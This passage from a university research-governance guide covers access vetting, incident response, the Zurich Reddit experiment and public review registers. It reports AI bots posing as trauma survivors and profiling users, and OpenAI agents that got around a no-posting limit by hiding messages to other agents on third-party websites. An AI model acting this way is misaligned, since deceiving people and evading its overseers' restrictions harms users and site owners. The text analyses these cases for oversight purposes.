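Somebody has to read the applications, answer questions and check the logs. If 60 groups apply in a year and each application takes two hours, vetting takes 120 hours. Checking logs for half an hour a week for each of ten admitted groups adds 250 hours over 50 weeks. The total of 370 hours is more than nine weeks of full-time work, and it will probably fall to the doctoral student who built the system unless the university assigns and pays someone else. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI needed "extensive negotiation" to reach agreements with its partners. They suggest vetting each applicant once for several models, which universities could do together.

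The vetting may also be unfair. The laboratory that built a system can favour its friends and exclude its critics, and users who fear losing access may keep quiet about faults. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. A single university could get some of this benefit by having someone outside the laboratory choose and by reserving a few places for researchers who have criticised the work.

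OpenAI's standard agreement with its GPT-2 partners is a useful starting point, but a university should not copy all of it. The agreement limited partners to approved uses, banned them from passing the model on, and required them to send OpenAI an update every four weeks. Partners also had to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher and could not publish without its approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. A university should also allow refusals only on safety grounds, but it should let a neutral person decide any dispute so that the university can't suppress an embarrassing result. The agreement also left partners with unlimited liability while limiting OpenAI's own, which a small college might be unable to accept.

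Restricted access makes research harder to repeat. Outside groups can't rerun an experiment on a demonstration that has closed, and a hosted model may change between tests. The university can reduce the problem by keeping a fixed version available to vetted users for, say, two years after the paper appears. If it offers nothing, others may build a substitute that differs from the original. When the Brown students made OpenWebText, their own version of GPT-2's training data, they could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered the original, and their attempts to contact GPT-2's authors failed. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) quotes Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, as saying that OpenWebText became a de facto industry standard because OpenAI never released the original.

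Restricting a release is hardest to justify when people can already download something equivalent. Restricting another small model like the one in the Toronto worm would do little to prevent such a worm, but the worm also relied on the withheld tools. A university should therefore check whether people can already download a complete agent of the same ability, not just a similar model.

Anyone has been able to download Evo 2, a general DNA model, since February 2025, so a university that vets users of a similar model that is no better will protect very little. Vetting could protect more if the model can generate human viruses, because Evo 2's developers tried to leave that ability out. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data includes human pathogens. Their developers consider them much less risky than Evo because they produce numerical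 descriptions of proteins for analysis and were not built to write new sequences. If they are right, a university could not use those models to justify releasing one that does write new sequences.

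## Answering public concern about a research system

The Toronto team announced its worm before anyone raised concerns, so it had time to prepare its answers. A university that first hears about a problem from a journalist, or from people affected by its system, may have only a day or two to respond, and it will cope better if it has already agreed who does what.

### Seven steps, in order

| Step | Who acts | Suggested deadline |
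|---|---|---|
| 1. Name one accountable official | President | The same day |
| 2. Stop the activity and preserve the records | Principal investigator and IT security | The same day, or at once if the system is still running |
| 3. Tell the people affected | The official | Three days |
| 4. State what is known and unknown | The official, with the press office | Three days, then every week |
| 5. Appoint an inquiry independent of whoever approved the project | President | Two weeks |
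| 6. Decide on data, publication and sanctions | The official, once the inquiry has reported | One month after the report |
| 7. Publish the findings | President | With the decisions |

A university should name one official to answer public concern about a research system, because otherwise the laboratory, the ethics committee and the press office will probably give different answers to the same question. The official should be senior enough to suspend the project and should have had no part in approving it.

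If the system is still acting on people, whoever can stop it should do so without first looking for an official. Otherwise, the official should suspend the work as soon as the facts are clear enough, as Minnesota's department heads did on the day they learned the details of the Linux study. The team should keep everything, including drafts and web pages. If data protection law may require the university to erase personal data, the university can lock the files and ask the regulator before deleting anything. For an AI system, the records include prompts, model versions, rejected outputs, and the team's correspondence with reviewers.

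The university should tell people whom the system deceived or profiled before they read about it in a newspaper. It should explain what happened, what information the team holds about them, how to withdraw that information from the study, and whom to contact. If the system acted inside a community, the university should first tell the people who run that community and let them comment on the message.

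The first public statement can be short. For an invented forum experiment, it might read:

"On 3 May we learned that researchers here had posted AI-written messages on a public forum without telling its members. The messages have stopped. We have found about 400 and are checking that number. We do not yet know whether the team followed the ethics committee's advice. The vice-president for research is responsible for our response and will report again on 10 May."

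This statement leaves out how risky or valuable the project was, because the university can't know that yet. If the alarm is based on a mistake, the university may only need to correct it, as the New York University team did when it told ESET that the ransomware ESET had found was the team's own.

The inquiry needs two or three people. At least one should come from another university, and one should understand the technology well enough to read the logs. Nobody who reviewed, funded or supervised the project should serve on it. The affected community could nominate a member or comment on the list of questions. Its members should be able to see every record and examine the reviewers' conduct as well as the researchers'.

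A university has three separate decisions to make: what to do with the data, whether the results should be published, and whether anyone should be penalized. It might delete the personal data, allow a limited account of the results, and still discipline the principal investigator. It should give the researchers a chance to respond before it decides. When it publishes its findings, it can leave out the names of junior staff, particularly if they have received threats, but it should include the text of any rule it has changed.

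The full seven-step procedure is for cases where a system has or may have harmed, deceived or exposed people. If people object only to a project's topic or to an unwelcome result, the official should instead explain the work and defend the researchers' freedom to do it.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment went through most of these stages in public. On r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies that shift their view. Volunteer moderators enforce the rules, which forbid AI-generated comments.

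The researchers wanted to know how persuasive large language models are outside the laboratory. They described the method in a four-month progress report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they circulated without their names. Their system first discarded posts that needed knowledge of recent events. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
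- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, a model wrote the reply after further training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account that gave no sign of being automated posted the winning reply, usually after about 15 minutes.

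The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments between November 2024 and March 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man," and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of these comments, the machine that wrote them falsely claimed a social, professional or personal identity. The category is broad and includes harmless-sounding claims such as working in technology, so not all of these comments invented a trauma.

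The researchers told the moderators that they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. A comment written as an invented rape survivor evidently passed this check. In a prompt published by 404 Media, the researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. An ethics committee won't find such an instruction in a summary of the method, so it should ask for the prompts.

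### What "six times as persuasive" meant

The researchers reported that their AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
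| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is much less certain that it reflects a difference between AI and people, because the researchers randomised only among the three kinds of AI comment. The human baseline came from people who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and some presumably wrote a single hurried line. A fair test would have randomly assigned comparable posts to a person or a machine.

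The system also posted only the best of 16 attempts, while most people write one. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a determined manipulator could achieve, since a manipulator could do the same, but it doesn't fairly compare a model with an ordinary person.

The system commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the other 583 later disappeared from the forum. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 comments earned roughly 70 deltas. In the worst case, if the other 583 comments earned none, the AI rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. That is still more than double the human figure, although a fair comparison would have to treat the human comments the same way.

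Some choices favoured the human commenters. The researchers counted a human success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion after a comment. They also checked whether the AI had gained from replying quickly, and reported that the result held.

A delta records that a user acknowledged a change of mind, possibly on one point and out of politeness. Nobody checked later whether the change lasted. Users of this forum have also asked for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than voters or shoppers. Because many comments relied on invented identities, the experiment can't show how persuasive an honest AI system would have been.

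The personalised and generic rates are so close that the difference could easily be due to chance. Profiling users was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and the results give no good evidence that it made the comments more persuasive.

### From private advice to public apology

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | A Zurich researcher presents the project to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, which advises changes |
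| September 2024 | The lead researcher leaves the university, by the university's account |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | The AI accounts post on the forum |
| 17 March 2025 | The researchers tell the moderators |
| 26 April 2025 | The moderators tell the forum's members |
| 28 April 2025 | Reddit's chief legal officer announces formal legal demands |
| 29 April 2025 | Reports appear that the researchers will not publish and that the university will tighten its reviews |

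The university's ethics committee had concerns about the Reddit experiment beforehand. The experiment was one of four studies in the application and the only one that used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow these recommendations, which the committee had no power to enforce. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

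The moderators and the researchers corresponded for more than a month before the members heard anything, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication and apologise publicly, according to Synopsis, a University of Lausanne site. The faculty's ethics committee replied that it had investigated and had formally warned the principal investigator. It declined to block publication, which it considered outside its powers. In a reply that Retraction Watch quoted, it wrote that the project "yields important insights, and the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal".

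The university held this position for about three days after the story became public. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It announced a detailed investigation and promised a stricter review process, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before experimental studies. The researchers had first apologised only for breaking the forum's rules, but later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", as quoted by Swissinfo.

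It never became clear who was responsible. A university media officer confirmed the formal warning to Retraction Watch, but the university told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students had worked on the project while it ran, and that the researchers were responsible. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the person who received the warning had already left Zurich, the warning could have had little practical effect; if not, the university had more responsibility than it admitted.

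Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law. When she spoke to Swissinfo, she had not yet opened a formal investigation, because she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or the individuals. A named official could have told her on the first day who had employed each researcher, who held the data and where.

### The researchers' case

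The researchers argued that the danger has to be measured in real conditions. Most earlier experiments had used paid volunteers who knew someone was observing them, and who may argue, concede and trust differently from people on a forum. If the researchers had announced which accounts were automated, they would have been studying how people respond to known bots. They told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

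This argument has some merit. People who want to manipulate an election won't ask moderators for permission, and the public needs to know whether they could succeed. The researchers reported that no user had ever raised a concern that the study's comments were machine-written, which a laboratory study could hardly have tested in the same way. They also chose a forum where people invite others to change their minds, which is kinder than arguing with people who haven't asked for it.

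The objectors mainly complained that nobody had consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disputed that deceiving people in an online community could count as low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned that the forum's members might stop trusting that they were talking to people. Such a loss of trust harms everyone who uses the forum, including people who never read an AI comment. A review form that covers only risks to individual participants will leave out this harm.

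Research does not always require consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explained when an ethics committee may waive it. Her conditions are a good standard for judging the experiment.

| Hurst's condition | How the experiment measures up |
|---|---|
| The risks are no greater than those of daily life | Probably not. Hurst thought that the false trauma therapist alone disqualified it. |
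| No other method can answer the question | Not for comparing AI with people. More arguable for finding out whether forum users notice bots. |
| The knowledge is worth the waiver | The question was important, but the comparison with people was weak. |
| Participants learn the truth as soon as possible and can withdraw their data | The researchers told the moderators after the experiment. They do not appear to have offered individual users a way to withdraw. |
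| Those who look after the community give permission | The researchers did not ask beforehand. |

Hurst added that she was judging in hindsight and might not have foreseen an AI system posing as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee can make such behavior easier to foresee by asking for sample outputs. If the samples had resembled the comments the accounts later posted, a reviewer who read ten would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one claim to a false identity.

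### Less intrusive designs

Other researchers have compared AI and human persuaders with the participants' consent. One study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), ran in February 2025, while the Zurich accounts were still posting. The team planned for 750 people to take a quiz. Some took it alone, and the others took it while a human or an AI system tried to influence their answers. Afterwards the team told the second group whether their persuader was a human or an AI, and gave everyone the correct answers, except to questions about future events.

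A larger project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), kept more of the secrecy. Participants in its four experiments agreed to take part in research but did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A computer randomly assigned each participant to one or the other, which allowed the fair comparison that the Zurich experiment lacked. The AI systems were more persuasive than the human experts.

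Researchers can be open about their methods even when they study harmful persuasion. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had an AI system argue for conspiracy theories. Participants knew they were talking to AI and that some of the information might be inaccurate. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy also had to go through a structured correction before they left.

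These studies give a better answer than the Reddit experiment did to the question of whether AI can out-argue people. But they don't show how bots fare among unpaid strangers who have no reason to suspect an experiment. The Reddit experiment's researchers were right that laboratory work leaves this out.

The researchers could still have asked first. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and pointed to a list of earlier studies on the forum. A reader commenting on the same article suggested a compromise borrowed from the philosopher Sissela Bok. If a study needs secrecy, researchers could ask people to agree in general terms to that kind of secrecy. For example, the moderators could have announced that some accounts might be automated during the next six months, that all of them would be revealed at the end, and that anyone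 could opt out in advance.

Such a notice would make users more suspicious and would probably lower the AI's success rate. This drawback is real but modest, because a finding that bots can persuade people who have been warned would be more alarming, and a null result would show that a simple warning helps. The moderators might also have refused, and the researchers would then have had to find another forum or build their own, with fewer users and less natural conversations. A research team is not entitled to use the community that best suits its question, however valuable the question is, particularly when volunteers have spent years making that community work.

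The experiment therefore fails mainly on permission and debriefing, both of which the committee's advice had covered. The weak comparison with people makes it even harder to argue that the knowledge gained was worth the deception.

### Defending the approval before any inquiry

When the committee called the risks minimal, the forum's ordinary members didn't yet know about the experiment, so none could have reported that an invented story had upset them or that they minded being profiled. The committee couldn't know how much harm there had been, and it could have answered the moderators by promising to find out.

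The committee was also judging a project it had reviewed itself. It had an interest in showing that its review had been sound, and perhaps in blaming researchers who had ignored its advice. Its conclusion may have been honest, but outsiders cannot tell. The inquiry therefore has to exclude everyone who reviewed the project, even those who objected to it.

University leaders can respond to early concern with neutral facts instead of a defence of the study. They may be tempted to defend it because silence looks like guilt and because they rightly want to support their staff. But a statement such as "The committee reviewed this study in April 2024 and gave the following advice" breaks the silence and supports anyone who acted properly. It would also have spared the University of Zurich the awkwardness of defending the study's value and then announcing an investigation into it days later.

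### Promising reform without a text

The University of Zurich promised a stricter process without publishing a draft rule, setting a date or naming anyone responsible. Readers could not tell whether it would change a form, give the committee the power to refuse a study, or do nothing. The university also does not appear to have published its investigation's findings.

The university eventually made a change. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a self-assessment form that researchers complete before collecting data, includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or group that participants belong to. In its notes, the committee mentions online platforms with their own rules and says that researchers will often need to work with the community's representatives.

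This question is probably new, since it is missing from the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), a very similar form that refers to Swiss cantons but does not name its university. If that checklist is Zurich's earlier version, the 2026 form is weaker in another respect, because a "yes" now leads only to a recommendation to apply to the committee, whereas in 2022 it made an application mandatory.

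The new question would have made the Reddit team consider the forum's ban on AI comments, but it might not have stopped them. Under the notes, researchers may depart from local rules if they weigh and justify any departure, and the Reddit researchers believed they had a justification. Some flexibility makes sense, since a platform could otherwise forbid all research that might embarrass it. But somebody other than the researchers should decide whether a departure is justified.

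The committee's advice to applicants, the University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), is firmer about deception. It allows researchers to deceive participants only if the expected benefit outweighs the deception and no honest method would work. Researchers must explain the deception to participants afterwards, including, where possible, to those who drop out early. The committee registers a study for up to four years and asks for a new application if the project changes enough to alter an answer on the checklist.

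Neither document has a rule on what happens to a study's clearance when the responsible researcher leaves. The advice to applicants covers departures only for thesis projects, where the application should name who will destroy the data. According to the university, the lead researcher left Zurich five months after presenting the project and ran it after leaving, while the draft still cited the university's approval. A university could close this gap with one sentence: "Clearance ends when the responsible researcher leaves, unless another member of staff takes over the project in writing." Anyone promising reform after a scandal should be able to produce such a rule and its effective date within weeks.

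### Treating non-publication as redress

The moderators had a good argument against publication. They wrote that it would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers", as quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*. Researchers who gain a well-known paper by breaking a community's rules set an example for others, so losing the paper is a reasonable deterrent. The Minnesota researchers accepted a similar argument when they withdrew their paper.

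Even if the decision not to publish deters other teams, it does not repair the harm this one did. No user learned from the decision that a model had guessed their ethnicity and politics, and it did not remove those guesses. Nor did it compensate the moderators, who had to explain the experiment to their members. Even at two minutes each, checking 1,700 comments would alone have taken them about 57 hours.

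Leaving the paper unpublished did not keep the results private either. The researchers withdrew public access to their draft by 30 April, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy and linked to it, and news organisations had reported the success rates. A year later, Jaidka and Ahmed used the moderators' archive to do their own study and shared their dataset. So the claim of six times the persuasive power of humans is still in circulation, and no journal's reviewers ever made the researchers correct or qualify it.

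Researchers in a milder case went further. They retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after complaints, and the lead author, Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University, apologised publicly to the community for the distress, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. Her team had talked to people with personal experience of the subject before deciding how to respond.

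A university in Zurich's position should first write to each user the accounts replied to, if Reddit will pass on the messages, and offer to delete that person's data. It could also pay for the work the experiment caused the moderators, or do that work for them. If the public still needs the result, the independent inquiry can publish a short account of the method, the figures and their weaknesses. The researchers would get no paper from it, so the deterrent would remain, and readers would have a more reliable source than a leaked draft.

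### KAIST and the boycott of 2018

KAIST, a leading science and technology university in South Korea, satisfied its critics with a much quicker answer. In February 2018, it opened a centre for military uses of AI with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. Press reports linked the centre to developing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision.

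In early April, more than 50 AI researchers from around the world announced in an open letter that they would boycott KAIST. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales in Sydney organised the letter. The signatories would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They wrote that they had already asked for this assurance and had not received it.

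KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, responded almost at once. He said publicly that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would not do research that violated human dignity, including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signatories called off the boycott within days.

KAIST's dispute was easier to resolve than Zurich's for several reasons. The critics made one clear demand of someone with the authority to meet it. Shin used the critics' wording in his reply, so it was clear that he had accepted their condition. The dispute was also about what the centre might do in future, which a commitment could settle, so KAIST could manage at first with a statement. Zurich needed an inquiry because the Reddit users had already been deceived, and they could not have learned what had happened from assurances about later studies.

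The boycott ended after KAIST made its promise, but before anyone outside could check what the centre was doing. The promise left KAIST free to do other military research with the same partner, and people disagree about how much control is "meaningful". One person might accept an operator who can cancel an attack within ten seconds, while another would insist that a person choose every target. But the signatories had asked only for an assurance, and they kept some leverage. They could resume the boycott if KAIST broke its promise, and the public wording gave them a standard by which to judge.

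A university that makes such a commitment should write it into the agreement with its partner, define the disputed term with examples, and name someone outside the project who can inspect the work. It should do this while critics are still paying attention, because it will have less reason to accept an inspector afterward.

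## Keeping records, reporting incidents and checking past decisions

KAIST's critics could hold the university only to a public statement. A university gives outsiders more to check if it keeps a public record of who reviewed each project, what they decided and why, and when they will reconsider it. It can publish this record even when it withholds a team's findings and methods, because attackers can rarely use information about decisions.

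The University of Toronto, for example, could probably have named the government bodies that the researchers who built the worm consulted, and said whether any of those bodies could have stopped the paper, without making the worm easier to build.

### A public register of reviewed projects

The research office should keep a web page with an entry for every project that gets a full societal-risk review, including those the university refuses. In the invented example of 600 projects a year, that is about 13 new entries. The page should also show how many projects were screened each year, how many were flagged and how many were cleared after a phone call, so that readers can see how the 13 were chosen.

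| Part of the entry | What to publish | What may stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Title, department, principal investigator and start date | Students' names, the name of anyone who has received threats, and the exact idea until the paper appears |
| Money and partners | Every funder, company and other university | Prices and trade secrets in the contract |
| Reviewers | Their expertise and any conflict of interest | Who reviewed which project, if the university publishes the panel's full membership |
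| Risks | Each serious harm the panel considered, in a sentence | Technical details that would help someone cause the harm |
| Decision | Date, conditions, reasons and the result of any appeal | Personal information |
| Withheld material | What kind it is, why the team withheld it, who may ask for it and the date of the next decision | The material itself |
| Later events | Incidents, changes to the set-up and the result of the later check | The name of an affected outsider who doesn't want publicity, and any flaw that nobody has repaired yet |

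Each omission should have a written reason and an expiry date. Once a year, someone from another university should read the complete entries and report publicly on whether the omissions were justified.

A rival learns little from a one-line description of a risky project, and many public funders already publish grant titles. Researchers may still worry that the register will attract rivals, protesters and thieves. Theft is the better reason for care, so the register should never show where a system is kept or who holds copies. Reviewers may also write blander comments if they expect the public to read them, so the university can publish the panel's agreed reasons and keep individual comments private.

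The following entry is invented. It describes the hacking agent as the register might show it in February 2027.

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Project | An AI agent that attacks a small test network; Department of Computer Science; began October 2026 |
| Money and partners | Federal research grant; no company involved |
| Reviewers | A computer security researcher, a lawyer and a sociologist from the panel, and a security specialist from another university. One panel member who had published with the team took no part. |
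| Risks | The agent could attack a machine outside the test. A reader could use the code against a hospital. |
| Decision | Cleared with conditions on 14 September 2026. The team must use twelve disconnected machines, which IT security inspects before the first run, and must not release code without a further decision. |
| Result so far | The team predicted that the agent would take over three machines. It took over seven on average. |
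| Withheld material | The code, because it would help attackers with little skill. The university will decide on restricted downloads by 1 December 2027. |
| Later events | On 3 November 2026 the logs stopped for 40 minutes because a disk was full. The student on watch ended the run. The team added an alarm for low disk space. |
| Later check | Due January 2028 |

### How two universities learned about OpenAI's agents

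A university may also be affected by another organisation's incident. On 4 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a German site into a message board for other agents. Five days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* listed more places where investigators had found traces of the agents, including link shorteners (tools that turn a long web address into a short one) at the University of Toronto and Vanderbilt University.

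The researchers who found the first site thought OpenAI had probably given the agents hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post on it. The agents got around this limit by using old sites that accept changes through unusual commands. Even requesting a page can leave a message. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that agents had requested one Vanderbilt news address tens of thousands of times, writing their queries and one person's access key for a crime database into a log that anyone could read.

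When the story appeared on 9 September, the University of Toronto said it was looking into it. Shortly afterwards, the university confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity" involving the tool, according to Reuters' updated story, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Neither the university nor OpenAI appears to have given the exact date of the notice. One investigator found that the activity on 18 newly found sites took place between May and July. If the agents used Toronto's tool in that period, the university heard from OpenAI roughly six weeks to four months later. It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew about the Toronto site when Reuters asked.

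Helmut Leitner, who hosts the German site, received an unsigned email a few hours after Reuters took its findings to OpenAI. He told Reuters that it "falls considerably short of what I expected". The site's operator had already spent hours cleaning up.

OpenAI has a partial defence. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), and had said the work could take months. It notified organisations as it went, and had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reported that the company also pointed out that a notice doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident. But the size of the review doesn't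 explain why, according to Reuters, OpenAI kept the German site secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A laboratory with twelve machines would have far less data to search and could give notice much sooner.

Universities should prepare to receive such notices too, by publishing a security contact and keeping web logs long enough to investigate. A university that deletes logs after 90 days would have had none from before 11 June when the story broke on 9 September. Keeping them for a year would be safer where privacy law allows it.

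### What to report, to whom and how soon

For a university's own projects, an incident is any event in which a system affects somebody or something outside the test or a promised control fails, even if nobody is hurt. The OpenAI agents' messages were closer to spam than to hacking, and a laboratory could easily have dismissed them as too minor to report.

| What happened | Whom to tell | How soon |
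|---|---|---|
| A control failed, but nothing left the test | IT security and the research office | The next working day |
| The system reached or changed something outside the test | IT security, the research office, the official who decides on flagged projects, and the owner of whatever the system reached | University staff the same day; the owner within 24 hours if they may need to act, otherwise within three days |
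| The system deceived people or exposed personal data | The same university staff, the ethics committee, the data protection officer and the people affected | University staff the same day; the people affected within three days; any regulator within the legal limit, usually 72 hours in the EU |
| Withheld code or data got out | The same university staff, and anyone who can limit the damage, such as a software company | 24 hours |
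| Someone outside misused released work | The official and the societal-risk panel | One week |

The research office should then check whether a funder or contract sets a shorter deadline. The reporting period should start when a team member first suspects an incident, because an investigation can take months.

The first notice to an outside owner can be brief, but a named person should sign it and give a telephone number. It should state what the system did, when, and from which accounts or network addresses, what the owner should check or remove, and what the university doesn't know yet. In the register, the university can generally withhold the names of affected organisations and leave them free to identify themselves. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* describes OpenAI following this practice.

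The first person to notice an incident will often be a student or technician whose supervisor would prefer to keep it quiet. They should be able to report it to someone outside the laboratory, preferably the person who already receives referrals about risky projects. The university should keep their identity confidential, but it can't rely on secrecy to protect them, because in a group of four people everyone will guess who made the report.

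For two years after someone makes a report, their supervisor should need approval from a person outside the group before ending the reporting person's funding or contract, removing their name from a paper, or failing their progress review. A student who wants to leave should get a new supervisor and enough money to finish. This matters most for foreign students, who may lose their visa if they lose their place. People who promptly report their own mistake should not face discipline for it unless it was reckless or deliberate.

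### The October 2026 letter

About 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on 13 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. David Lie, the Toronto computer scientist who had reviewed the worm paper, helped draft the letter. In BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, he said the signatories were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing".

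*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) recommends that organisations immediately adopt containment that gives a high degree of assurance, and at first keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. It also calls for an international body to set standards for safely giving such models more access and to keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report security incidents involving such failures to this body, which would eventually make the incidents public.

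The letter would cover university laboratories, because it addresses "organizations developing, deploying, and testing cyber-capable AI models" and makes no exception for academic research. Many signatories are professors asking for rules that would bind their own groups. The Toronto worm would clearly fall within its wording, although it ran on a small free model. But the letter doesn't define "cyber-capable" or set a deadline for publication, and nobody has to follow it.

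The EU AI Act can't be the whole answer for universities because it excludes most of their research, although Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that it was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. A laboratory that wants guidance now can start with the advice on containing AI agents written for Canada's AI safety institute by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Organisations can adapt the advice to their own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* (2026).

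Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reports that this was because he believes the recent incidents point mainly to engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. Reuters reports the same view but doesn't present it as his reason for not signing, so the explanation is thinly sourced. Someone who holds this view could still support incident reporting, because engineers learn from records of failures. The letter also accepts that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary security practice.

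### Comparing predictions with what happened

An incident report covers a single event, so a university also needs to know whether its decisions were sound in projects where nobody reported anything.

*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that ethics committees should review some projects again after they end. When a committee reviews a plan, it has only predictions of harm and benefit. Once it approves the plan, researchers tend to treat ethics as finished. Continuing supervision could help, but committees often lack the staff for it and settle for a short annual report. After the project, people can compare the actual harms and benefits with those the researchers predicted, and discuss problems that nobody foresaw.

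Dawson and colleagues would keep the existing review and add the later review in proportion to a project's risk and novelty. Researchers would begin the later review, and committee members, participants and community representatives could join them. In response to the complaint about extra paperwork, Dawson and colleagues leave the format open, since a team meeting might be enough. They also expect researchers to fear that being frank could lead to lawsuits or lost funding, so they say the aim should be to learn, although serious violations must still have consequences.

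The paper argues for these benefits but acknowledges that somebody still has to test whether they are real. It also focuses mainly on health research in humanitarian crises. The point about predictions applies well to AI, where a judgement about one model can be wrong for the next, as AISI found. However, harm from AI research is harder to trace, because a health researcher can ask participants what happened to them, while a university can't find everyone attacked with its published code. The reviewers should record where they looked for misuse, and should not treat finding none as proof that none occurred.

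A university should handle the two jobs of such a review separately. The team can discuss its mistakes in private and publish the lessons. Someone outside the team should check for evidence that the promised precautions were taken, and record the result in the register. An inquiry after a scandal must exclude the original reviewers, but a routine check can include one of them, who will learn from how the forecast turned out.

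For the invented hacking agent, the check in January 2028 might produce this:

| Prediction or promise | What the checkers found | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would take over three machines | It took over seven on average | Records of the runs |
| The agent might contact an outside machine | They found no contact, including during the 40 minutes without logs | The network's own records |
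| IT security would inspect all twelve machines | It inspected eleven; the team replaced the twelfth later | Inspection report and purchase records |
| The team would release no code without a decision | A former student had left an old copy in a public folder | A search for the code's file names and digital fingerprints |

The last finding is a new incident, and the team should report it as one. The third may be harmless, but it shows that the inspection rule needs to cover replacements. Many promises are just as easy to check. For example, the Stanford team promised to explain its sensor's privacy features in every paper, and anyone can read the papers to see whether it did.

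If each check takes six hours, checking 13 projects takes 78 hours a year. Checking another ten that the research office cleared by phone, at three hours each, brings the total to 108 hours, or less than three weeks of one person's time. The second group is worth including because the phone calls may have missed some risks.

The results may justify less caution as well as more. Dawson and colleagues suggest that committees might systematically overestimate risks. If the feared harm never appears in a certain kind of project, the panel should relax its conditions for such projects. This will take time, because 13 projects are too few to judge a forecast. If each has a 10% chance of an incident, three or more incidents will occur by chance in about one year out of seven. Universities could learn faster by combining their registers.

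### Measures of whether review works

| Measure | A good result |
|---|---|
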